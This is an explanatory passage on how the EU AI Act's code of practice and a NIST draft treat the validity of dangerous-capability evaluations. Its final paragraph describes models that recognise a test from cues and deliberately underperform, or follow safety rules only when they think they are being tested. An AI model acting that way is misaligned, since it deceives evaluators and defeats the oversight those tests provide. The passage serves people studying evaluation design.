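The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. While officials were working out the details, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed that these evaluations should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The first three now appear in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Developers can choose to follow this code to meet their obligations under the Act.

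The code defines *internal validity* as accuracy within the test setting. Developers can support it by using large samples and keeping test questions out of training data. An evaluation has *external validity* if its results can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. To demonstrate this, a developer might document the test environment, list how it differs from the real world and show that the environment was varied.

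Such a list is a useful start, because people have to identify a difference before they can check whether it matters. But listing a difference does not show that it is harmless. A developer could truthfully record that its practice networks have no human defenders and still not know how defenders would change the result. The code allows the method of demonstration to vary with the risk and sets no limit on how far a test may depart from real conditions.

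Its requirements on effort are more specific. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes them, developers must draw out a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art, including more computing time, better tools and further training. These methods must match both the resources of likely misusers and the way the developer expects people to use the model. An evaluator following this rule would not rely on single attempts with a basic prompt if likely misusers could do better.

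In the United States, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is voluntary. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft treats external validity as one principle of test design, along with comparability between models, cost control and getting the best performance out of a model. They want NIST to add reliability to these principles.

The European code also covers models that behave differently because they recognize a test, and its definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately doing worse. Such a model could fail every proxy task and still be able to do the real one. A model might also follow its safety rules only when it recognizes a test. In both cases, the model responds to a cue that it is being tested, such as an unrealistic company name or a puzzle with an obvious hidden answer.
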